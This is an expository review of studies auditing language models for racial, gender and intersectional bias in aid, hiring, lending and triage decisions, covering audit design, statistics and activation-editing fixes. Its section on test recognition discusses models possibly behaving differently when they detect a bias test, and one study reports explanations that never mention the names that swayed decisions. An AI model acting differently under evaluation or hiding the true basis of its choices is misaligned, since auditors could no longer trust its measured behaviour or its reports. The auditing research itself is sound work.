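Audits that use the same kind of cue can find opposite biases in the same model. *FairFund-Bench* lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found a preference for women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B to choose among job candidates, and the models preferred women. When the researchers instead asked them to propose a salary for one candidate at a time, the models offered women less than equally qualified men.

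The number of people in the prompt can't explain every conflict, because six of the eight audits showed models only one person at a time and still disagreed with one another. The age of the models may also matter. Gao and colleagues kept the question the same, and their oldest model leaned the opposite way from most of the later ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of a gender gap may also depend on gendered language in the job description. The eight audits differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't separate the causes. Isolating the effect of format requires an experiment that gives the same models the same cases in several formats.

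### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk had 14 models rate single requests for financial aid from 1 to 5, rank several requests by priority, and divide $10,000 among several claimants. The requests were based on 75 handwritten appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. These covered 15 situations, each in five versions that gave different reasons for the hardship. Combining the appeals with names from four races and two genders made 600 requests.

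When the models rated one request at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants on average. The gaps for Hispanic claimants, who came 0.044 places behind, and for Black claimants were not statistically significant. The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and the gap was tiny. Moving an Asian claimant from just above a white claimant to just below in one ranking out of 30 would produce a gap of that size.

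How the models divided money depended heavily on how obvious the comparison was. In the transparent audit, the appeals were identical apart from the names, so the group contrast was obvious. Nearly every model gave every claimant the same amount. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the sets that varied race. In the disguised audit, each claimant described a different situation, which hid the group contrast. The typical model split the money equally in 2 percent of the disguised sets that varied race. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent sets and $121 in the disguised ones, and the average gender gap was $25 and $102.

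For these averages, Lukk took the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so chance differences between groups add to the average instead of cancelling out. If the amounts a model gives to comparable claimants had a standard deviation of $500, an unbiased model would still show an average gap of more than $50 over the 120 disguised sets that varied race. An equal split removes this chance variation along with any bias, so part of the difference between $36 and $121 may be noise. The benchmark has no disguised sets that vary only the situation and take all the names from one group, which would have shown how much of the difference is noise. Its disguised sets that keep both race and gender fixed also vary the reason for the hardship.

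The reason for the hardship mattered more than the name. People whose hardship came from outside circumstances received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it.

### How a balanced layout hides the comparison

A disguised audit needs different stories in each prompt, but the stories must not favour any group overall. Lukk used a Graeco-Latin square, a layout that balances two things at once across several prompts:

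| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

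Over the four prompts, each group tells every story once and appears in every position once. Suppose a model would award the four stories $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 on merit. Without bias, each group receives $10,000 in total, an average of $2,500 per prompt.

Now suppose the model takes $90 from each Black claimant and gives $30 of it to each of the others. In the first prompt, the white claimant gets $4,030 and the Black claimant gets $2,910. Someone who read only that prompt would attribute the difference to the stories. Across all four prompts, however, Black claimants average $2,410 and everyone else averages $2,530, a gap of $120. Averaging across the prompts cancels out the effect of the stories, and it would also cancel out a bonus for the person listed first.

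### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 invented applications in each field and the same 40 names that Lukk used. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four.

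Before collecting data, the researchers chose their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also made 36 planned comparisons across four groups, three fields and three formats, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

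The ratings still differed slightly in the direction Lukk had found. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half the gap in the aid study. Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003. With 36 comparisons, a single result passes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction only if its p-value is below about 0.0014. The data are therefore consistent with either a small ratings advantage for Black applicants or no advantage.

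#### What the null result excludes

Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps from the aid study as margins for their equivalence tests. The table shows whether their data exclude gaps of that size between Black and white applicants.

| Gap in the aid study | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 points in ratings | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 0.067 places in rankings | excluded | not excluded | not excluded |

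The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out the ranking gap. After seeing that result, the researchers added 600 more groups of four applicants. The combined data rule out a gap larger than 0.052 places in either direction. The smallest gap the researchers could reliably detect was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

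Tests with planted disparities gave similar results for the method's sensitivity. The analysis of the triage rankings estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, which are about the size of the disputed gaps, at 0.08 and 0.03, but both confidence intervals included zero.

The extended hiring test compared only Black and white applicants, so it also rules out less than it may appear to. The margin of 0.067 places was the penalty for Asian claimants in the aid study, which found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Asian job applicants also had no significant ranking penalty, but the equivalence test doesn't rule one out.

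The two studies also treated ties differently. Lukk counted tied ranks as invalid, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed them and caution that their result may not apply to forced rankings. This difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study tied none of the disguised groups, and including the tied rankings in Lukk's analysis changed the racial gaps by at most 0.002 places.

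Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's aid requests to their five models. The models ranked Asian claimants 0.064 places behind white ones, close to the original 0.067, and rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher. Both confidence intervals included zero. The researchers conjecture that something about the aid requests produces the reversal.

### Listing order and forced choices

In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore have good evidence that listing order matters, but not that it matters more than race.

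If a model gives an advantage to the applicant listed first, an experiment can avoid favouring any group by listing each group first equally often. A real employer may not balance the order. If its software lists applicants alphabetically, people named Chen or Garcia will benefit more often than people named Washington or Williams.

The label attached to a place in a list can also affect a model's ranking. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found that one trained ranking model did especially well when the matching résumé came first. Much of this advantage came from the label "A", which the first résumé always had.

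Order matters most when the options are almost equally good and the model has to pick one. In *Beyond the Name*, nine models compared a résumé with the same résumé plus a section on community activities and interests. When the prompt forbade ties, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Minority candidates also appeared to be chosen only 39 percent as often as Anglo candidates, far below the 80 percent rule of thumb. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons.

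The paper attributes the apparent disparity to listing order and a preference for more complete résumés. A preference for completeness can explain why the longer version won, but not why résumés with a neutral extra section won more often (64.8 percent) than those with ethnic cues in the extra section (58.8 to 63.4 percent). Some of that difference could be a reaction to the cues, but the models did declare ties, which suggests that any preference based on the cues was weak.

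An option to decline can also hide a model's preference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the decision model Jev questions about people that the text didn't answer. Jev correctly chose "unknown" 99.5 percent of the time, but the probabilities it gave the other answers leaned towards the stereotype. They also describe an audit by Pawarbi (2026) that found no demographic effect in Jev and traced this partly to a "don't know" option and a bonus for the option listed first. An employer whose software has no "don't know" option would need a separate test.

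### Whether models recognise a bias test

Lukk's equal splits could mean that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied how six models responded to test-like wording. They gave the models a physical attribute, such as being bald, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Some prompts asked for the first word that came to mind and others for the first "gendered pronoun". The researchers also varied whether the prompt was a sentence to continue or a question with an instruction.

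For most models, changing the prompt moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Test-like wording made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made the topic of gender more obvious in two published bias tests, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed.

Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected the test. The models may have learned from their training text that discussions of gender bias use neutral language. Asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making a prompt look like a test.

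In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model a request it had received earlier and asked it directly what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, and the other let the model answer in its own words.

| What differed among the four applications | Picked "fairness test" from the list | Described one in its own words |
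|---|---|---|
| Only the names, one from each race | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the quality of the application | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no demographic contrast, so the 74 percent are false positives caused by offering the answer in a list. The 70 percent for disguised audits is therefore poor evidence that models recognise them as tests. Answers to the open question suggest that they rarely do, although a simple keyword search classified those answers and nobody independently checked the classifications. Even a model that identifies a test when asked may not have considered the possibility while making its decision.

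In the row for hobbies and neighbourhoods, the models tied all the applicants when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, just as they did when only race differed. This also bears on Lukk's argument that models split money equally in response to race and gender in particular. Lukk's evidence is that models rarely split it equally when the appeals gave different reasons for the hardship. But a reason for hardship can be relevant to who should get help, whereas a hobby is irrelevant to who should get a job.

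The models may therefore have treated the applicants equally because their applications were equally good. But the models also called the hobby comparisons fairness tests, so the experiment can't show whether they did so for that reason or because they recognized a test. Lukk acknowledges that equal treatment may be the right answer when only the names differ.

### Company details and strict selection

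Adding information that an employer would normally provide also makes an audit less artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real résumés of information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompts contained little other information, the racial gaps were close to zero.

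The researchers then named an employer, such as Meta or General Motors, and added text about its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. The models then consistently favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points. The table gives averages over the four instructions for three commercial models. Each cell shows the share of candidates accepted, followed by the gap in favour of Black candidates in percentage points.

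| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | 84%, gap 1 | 80%, gap 0 | 75%, gap 1 |
| Meta details, yes or no | 68%, gap 9 | 49%, gap 8 | 59%, gap 7 |
| Meta details, with written reasoning | 84%, gap 2 | 87%, gap 0 | 80%, gap 4 |
| Meta details, reasoning and strict selection | 62%, gap 8 | 47%, gap 7 | 20%, gap 5 |

The Claude model was Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the others, so its results with and without reasoning are not directly comparable. The simple prompts also didn't eliminate every gap, since GPT-4o favoured women by nearly four points even without company details.

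#### The effect of a higher bar

Each model's gaps were larger in the rows where it accepted fewer candidates. A model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently, so a stricter prompt may expose a preference that was already there, though this can explain only part of the change.

Mistral Small, one of four open models in the study, accepted 87 percent of candidates with the simple prompts and 40 percent when the prompts included details about Meta. Its racial gap in acceptance rates grew from 2 to nearly 12 points. If the model's résumé scores follow a bell curve and it accepts those above a bar, a preference strong enough to produce the larger gap would have produced a gap of about 6 points with the simple prompts. The actual gap with those prompts was 2 points, so the company details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as raising the bar.

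Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but removing the statements left gaps of similar size. The instructions against discrimination might have contributed, for example by drawing attention to race. The experiment can't test this because every prompt with the company details also included such an instruction.

#### Explanations and reasoning

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, given the same résumé under two names, it accepted Tamika Williams and praised her transferable skills, but rejected Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

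Asking for reasoning also has no consistent effect on bias. It reduced the gaps in the table, though a higher acceptance rate could explain much of GPT-4o's reduction. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the small rating advantage the models gave Black applicants almost disappeared. But in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that asking for explanations may amplify bias.

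#### Comparison with the later nulls

Vohra and Ravikiran's models accepted 56 percent of job applicants, which left room for a racial gap to appear, but the gap was only 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Their prompts didn't name an employer, describe its culture or set a strict quota, so this null result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks's finding.

*Minimal But Conditional* came closer to a direct challenge, because the gaps stayed very small despite mentions of "culture fit". But it didn't reproduce the long company descriptions, and a short mention of culture may not have the same effect.

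The audits also tested different models. Karvonen and Marks used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers may have reduced the problem since then. Running the original prompts on the five newer models would show whether the models have improved or the later audits were just an easier test. Until then, an employer that gives its software a company description and a strict quota should audit that exact prompt rather than rely on a null result from a simpler one.

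## Effects of combined identities and how to design tests for them

An audit that tests race and gender separately can miss harm to people who belong to a particular combination of groups. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) illustrates this problem with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued their employer. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. It later laid off workers by seniority during a recession, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The five women argued that the seniority system perpetuated the effects of past discrimination.

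A federal district court in Missouri ruled against them in 1976. It would consider a claim of race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", which it feared would create a new "super-remedy". The court found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. *Intersectionality* recounts that the court thought the race claim belonged in another lawsuit, whose plaintiffs included Black men. A law article by Pappoe describes a continuing split among federal appeals courts over whether Black women can bring a combined claim.

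Testing for bias by sex and race separately can miss harm to people in a combined group. In an invented example, a company receives applications from 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 Black men and 20 Black women. It accepts half of each group except the Black women, all of whom it rejects. The acceptance rate is 47.6 percent for women (200 of 420) and 50 percent for men, so the impact ratio is 0.95. The rate is 41.7 percent for Black applicants (50 of 120) and 50 percent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios pass the 80 percent rule of thumb.

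Substitution audits usually test each combination equally often, so a larger group's results can't mask a smaller group's in this way. But opposite effects can still cancel out. If a model accepts 50 percent of white men and Black women, and 60 percent of white women and Black men, the average is 55 percent for each race and each gender. Swapping identities would not have exposed the General Motors rule, because it treated everyone with the same start date alike.

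### What counts as an interaction

An interaction is the part of a combined identity's effect that the separate effects of its components do not predict. Suppose a model selects applicants at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% |
| Black | 30% | 20% |

White men have a rate of 60 percent. The rate is 20 points lower for white women, 30 points lower for Black men and 40 points lower for Black women. If the race and gender gaps simply added together, Black women's rate would be 10 percent. Their actual rate is 20 percent, so the interaction is 10 points in their favour, even though they fare worst overall.

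The interaction disappears if the auditor compares rates by ratio rather than by difference. Women's rate is two thirds of men's for both races, and the Black rate is half the white rate for both genders. Multiplying 60 percent by two thirds and then by a half gives 20 percent, which is exactly the rate for Black women. If race and gender both affect the rate, a table with no interaction on one of these scales must have one on the other.

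Differences are the right scale for counting the people affected. Closing the gender gap in this table would give 20 more interviews to every 100 white women who apply but only 10 more to every 100 Black women. Ratios are better for comparing jobs with very different selection rates, and they match the legal impact ratio. They also suit screening in separate stages. If one stage passes Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, and another passes women at two thirds the rate of men, the two stages together produce this table even though neither singles out Black women.

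Many researchers use logistic regression, which compares odds and would give a third result here. A white woman's odds of selection are 0.44 times a white man's, while a Black woman's are 0.58 times a Black man's. Publishing all four rates is safest because it lets readers calculate the interaction on any scale. If a gap changes direction, as the gender gap did in the example with rates of 50 and 60 percent, there is an interaction on every scale.

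### How much data an interaction needs

The statistician Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why interactions are harder to detect than average gaps. Suppose an auditor divides N decisions equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the decisions within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The average racial gap compares two halves of the data, while the interaction combines four quarters:

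standard error of the racial gap = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect an average gap of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the gap, detecting it takes about 16 times the sample.

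For yes-or-no decisions with rates near 50 percent, σ is about 0.5. An auditor would need 19,600 independent decisions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a racial gap of two percentage points. The same chance of detecting a two-point interaction would require 78,400 decisions, and a one-point interaction would require 313,600. With only 19,600 decisions, the auditor would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting the one-point interaction. By Gelman's calculation, the estimates that reached significance would exaggerate the size of that interaction more than threefold on average.

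Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a gap of the same size, although some guides deny this. *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) traces their mistake to a true statement, that a regression can detect coefficients of equal size equally well. If the regression codes each characteristic as −1 or +1, the coefficient for race is half the racial gap, but the coefficient for the interaction is only a quarter of the interaction. The interaction must therefore be twice as large as the racial gap for the two coefficients to be equal.

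An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats Black women worse than white men can test only those two groups, without measuring the interaction. This takes a quarter of the total sample needed to detect an interaction of the same size. It is also closer to the comparison that the women at General Motors wanted the court to consider.

### Choosing which combinations to test

The number of combinations grows quickly as an auditor adds characteristics. Four races, three genders, five age groups, two disability states and three social classes make 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 360 profiles. Testing all of them is called full crossing, and the alternatives reduce the work by leaving some profiles out.

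| Design | Profiles | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 360 | precision for each profile, on a fixed budget |
| Covering array for every pair | 20 | reliable estimates of effects, and many three-way combinations |
| Fractional design for separate effects and pairwise interactions | at least 68 | effects specific to three or more characteristics together |
| Latin square for three characteristics with three values each | 9 instead of 27 | all interactions |

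A covering array is a set of test profiles that includes every pair of values, such as "Black" and "disabled", at least once. Race and age alone form 20 pairs, so the array needs at least 20 profiles, which are also enough to cover all the other pairs. Software testers use covering arrays to find faults with few tests. The arrays work well when one case is enough to reveal the fault, for example when a model refuses to answer. They measure bias poorly because each combination of race and age appears in only one profile, with one gender, one class and one disability state. If that profile gets a low score, the auditor can't tell which characteristics caused it. The 20 profiles also leave out at least 167 of the 367 possible three-way combinations.

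A fractional design tests a subset of the profiles, chosen so that the auditor can estimate certain effects by assuming the others are zero. In the example, a regression estimates one baseline, 12 separate effects and 55 pairwise interactions, so it needs at least 68 profiles.

Testing a smaller fraction of the possible profiles can give badly misleading results. Suppose an auditor wants to test race, gender and disability with only four of the eight possible profiles: a disabled Black woman, a disabled white man, a Black man without a disability and a white woman without one. Each characteristic appears equally often, and so does each pair of characteristics. But if the model's only bias is to score Black women ten points lower, the two disabled profiles will average five points lower than the other two, and the auditor would report a disability penalty that doesn't exist.

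A Latin square has the same weakness. With three races, three genders and three classes, it uses nine profiles to pair each race once with each gender and once with each class. If race and gender interact, some of that effect will appear to come from class. Lukk's balanced layout for aid requests has a similar trade-off. One set of four prompts can show how a group fares on average, but not whether it fares badly with a particular story.

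#### Stabilising small cells

Full crossing avoids these confusions, but it leaves less data for each profile. An auditor who wanted 100 yes-or-no answers for each of the 360 profiles would need 36,000 in total, and the standard error for each profile's rate would still be about five percentage points. Even if the model treated every profile identically, the lowest of the 360 rates would be about 15 points below the average by chance.

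Multilevel models reduce this problem by combining each profile's observed rate with a prediction based on the separate effects of race, gender and the other characteristics:

estimate = prediction + w × (observed rate − prediction)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the observed rate, and τ measures how much the profiles' true rates vary around their predicted rates. The model estimates τ from how much more the observed rates vary than they would from noise alone.

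Suppose the prediction for one profile is 50 percent, its observed rate is 40 percent and τ is three points. With 100 answers, s is five points and w is 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26, so the estimate is 47.4 percent. With 1,000 answers, s falls to 1.6 points, w rises to 0.78 and the estimate is 42.2 percent. The more answers a profile has, the less its estimate depends on the prediction.

This prevents false alarms, but it also understates the harm when a system does single out one small group. Someone auditing software can check by collecting a few thousand new answers for the profile in question, which nobody could do with an employer's past decisions.

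### Black men and women in hiring experiments

Wilson and Caliskan found that the embedding models they studied mostly favoured white names. They also compared combined identities, two groups at a time. The table shows how many of the 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, significantly favoured each group.

| Comparison | Favoured first group | Favoured second group | No significant gap |
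|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

Black men clearly fared worst. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the sum of the race and gender biases doesn't explain this, but their main results are counts of significant tests, not estimates of an interaction. Such counts can make two nearly equal gaps look different, because one may be just large enough to be significant and the other just too small. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies of interactions seem to succeed.

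The seven tests in which Black women were ahead of white women are better evidence of an interaction. In the same seven combinations of model and occupation, white men were significantly ahead of Black men, so the racial gap was in opposite directions for women and men. This is an interaction on any scale. By chance alone, we would expect fewer than one significant result in favour of Black women.

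The overall racial result depended on how common the names were, but name frequency probably does not explain this pattern, because the white names were more common than the Black names by about the same factor for both genders. The particular names may still have contributed, since one of the names for Black men was Abdul, which may also suggest a religion.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found a disadvantage for Black men in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They had five chat models rate several candidates together, and according to *FairFund-Bench*, the models favoured women and penalised Black men. This pattern can arise without an interaction between race and gender. If a model adds two points for women and subtracts one for Black candidates, Black men score one point below white men, and Black women score one point above white men. An interaction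 would require the racial gap to differ between men and women.

Lukk's benchmark tests race and gender together by having a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man make identical appeals for money. The typical model gave all four the same amount every time, so there was no race or gender gap and no interaction between the two. Lukk ran this test only in the transparent format, where equal splits leave little room for an interaction to appear.

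The best evidence against large interactions in hiring comes from Wang and colleagues, who analysed 1.4 million choices by 20 post-trained models. In their regression with interactions, among candidates without a disability, the models picked white women 1.14 times as often as white men, and Black men 1.10 times as often. If these two effects multiplied, the models would pick Black women 1.25 times as often as white men. The estimate was 1.23, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined effect runs from 4 percent below the predicted value to 1 percent above it.

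The interactions of disability with race and gender were not significant either, and their confidence intervals exclude interactions larger than about 4 percent. The regression measures ratios, but whether effects are added or multiplied matters little when they are this small. Advantages of 14 and 10 percent combine to 24 percent if added and 25 percent if multiplied.

These results are averages over all the models and 177 occupations, so interactions in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The regression also had no term for all three characteristics together, so it couldn't detect a penalty specific to disabled Black women. The results don't contradict Wilson and Caliskan's, because Wang and colleagues tested chat models with explicit labels instead of embedding models with names.

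### Race and sex in emergency triage

The largest combined effects come from a medical audit. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models real emergency records in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The models rated urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5. GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 2.38 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women and 3.05 for white men, a gap of about two thirds of a level.

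Lee and colleagues write that biases were most pronounced at particular intersections, and they report a significant result for "Sex × Race" in four models. This was a test of whether any of the 12 versions differed, not the test for an interaction that the label usually refers to, so a racial gap that was the same for men and women could make it significant. In Llama 3.1, for example, the result was significant even though men and women differed by at most 0.03 levels in every racial group.

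The published averages allow a rough check for interactions. The predicted rating in the table below is the rating for white men plus the separate effects of sex and race.

| Model and group | White men | White women | Men in the group | Predicted for women in the group | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Native Hawaiian | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.55 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Native Hawaiian | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.22 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
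| Claude 3 Sonnet, Asian | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.64 |

The large gap in GPT-4o mini was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, so the combination itself gave Native Hawaiian women no extra priority. In Claude 3 Haiku, the gap exactly equaled the sum. A gap of two thirds of a level could still matter greatly in an emergency department, where priority levels determine who waits.

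Claude 3 Sonnet may show a true interaction between race and sex. The label "Asian" made no difference for men, and sex made little difference for white patients, but the model rated Asian women 0.36 levels more urgent than the separate effects predict. However, this is the most striking of many possible comparisons, and Lee and colleagues give no standard error for it. All 12 of the model's averages are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that they come from only 42 of the 190 patients in the full set.

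When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank to about 0.23 levels. The separate effects of race and sex still accounted for almost all of the remaining gap.

### Changes that appear only in combination

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias that tests of single characteristics miss. The software finds words for two characteristics in an existing text, replaces each word separately and then replaces both. It discards any new version whose grammatical structure differs too much from the original. The bias counts as hidden if the model's answer stays the same after each single replacement but changes when both words are replaced.

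In one example, GPT-3.5 judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The review mentioned "people who make the world laugh" and "British moviegoers", and the model called it negative. The answer stayed the same when only "British" was changed to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women", but with both changes the model called the review positive.

Souani and colleagues tested 18 models on five tasks, and 14.61 percent of the generated texts revealed intersectional bias. They count any change in the answer after two replacements as intersectional bias, even if one of the replacements would have caused it alone. In 16.62 percent of these cases, or about 2.4 percent of all the generated texts, the bias was hidden, meaning that neither replacement alone changed the answer.

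Some of the hidden cases may be noise. If a model's noise floor were 5 percent on every text, the same pattern would appear by chance in about 2.4 percent of them. The 18 models include BERT, an older type of model that normally gives the same answer every time, so noise probably doesn't explain all the cases. Some replacements also changed more than a person's identity. One changed a reviewer's description of a film from "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly", which is a different opinion of the film.

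An answer can change only when two characteristics are replaced together, even if their effects inside the model add up rather than interact. Suppose a model calls a review positive when its internal score is above 50, and the original review scores 45. If each replacement adds three points, either one alone leaves the answer negative, but both together raise the score to 51 and make the answer positive. An auditor who can obtain the probability of each answer can check whether the probability of "positive" rises steadily with each replacement or jumps only when both are present.

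## What the model represents internally about a person's group

Even if an audit finds no gap in a model's answers, the model may still treat groups differently on other prompts. Karvonen and Marks measured racial gaps close to zero until they added company details to the prompts. If researchers could find where a model encodes race, they might get a warning before such a gap appears, and they might learn whether a proxy, such as a college, affects the model in the same way as a name.

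Karvonen and Marks studied models whose answers showed no gap between groups on simple prompts, looking for internal signs that a gap would appear on realistic ones. They measured which internal features most influenced the choice between yes and no. Models with more race and gender features among these tended to develop larger gaps on realistic prompts. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because they had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis. They also couldn't reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail.

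### Reading a feature and testing whether the model uses it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, often with several thousand numbers per list. If each list had only two numbers, it could be plotted as a point on graph paper, and a direction would be an arrow on that paper. Moving the point in a particular direction often corresponds to changing one feature of the text, such as whether it is about a man or a woman.

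A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, trained one to distinguish Black from white patients, using hospital discharge summaries and two small Google Gemma 2 models. They first ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts them into about 16,000 features, few of which are active at once. Although only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race, a single feature in the larger model ranked a random Black patient above a random white one 72 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). The corresponding feature in the smaller model was active on the words "Black" and "African American" and on mentions of conditions more common among Black patients, but also of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

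A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about race, but the model may not use that information in its decisions. Gemini 3.6 Flash could identify applicants with elite Chilean surnames but scored them almost the same as other applicants.

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the model's activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the Black feature while two models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

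These results show that the feature can affect the answer, but race may not be the reason. The feature is also active on mentions of gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it could have suggested violence directly. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary mention of race.

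### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used an intervention to remove differences between groups. They found directions for race and gender from the short invented decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had written, and then applied the edit to real résumés. For race, the procedure at each layer has four steps:

1. Average the activations for texts about white people, and do the same for texts about Black people.
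2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary a lot for other reasons count less. Scale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along u:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. In a two-dimensional example, suppose u is (1, 0) and the group averages lie at 2 and −1 along it, so the midpoint is 0.5. An activation of (2.4, 3) is at position 2.4, so the edit subtracts 1.9 from its first number and gives (0.5, 3). An activation of (−1.3, 3) from the other group also becomes (0.5, 3). The two differed only in the first number, so later layers now receive the same input for both.

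Setting the first number to zero would also make the two activations equal, but if the group averages were 12 and 9, zero would be far from the values the later layers normally receive. In preliminary tests, zeroing severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, whose activations are unusually large.

The researchers edited four open models at every layer and token. Afterwards, the gaps in acceptance rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company details that had previously produced large gaps. The edit also worked when the employer was General Motors and the prompt demanded strict selection.

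The researchers measured the edit's side effects by testing the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recording how many candidates the models accepted. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU score | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, company details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
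| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

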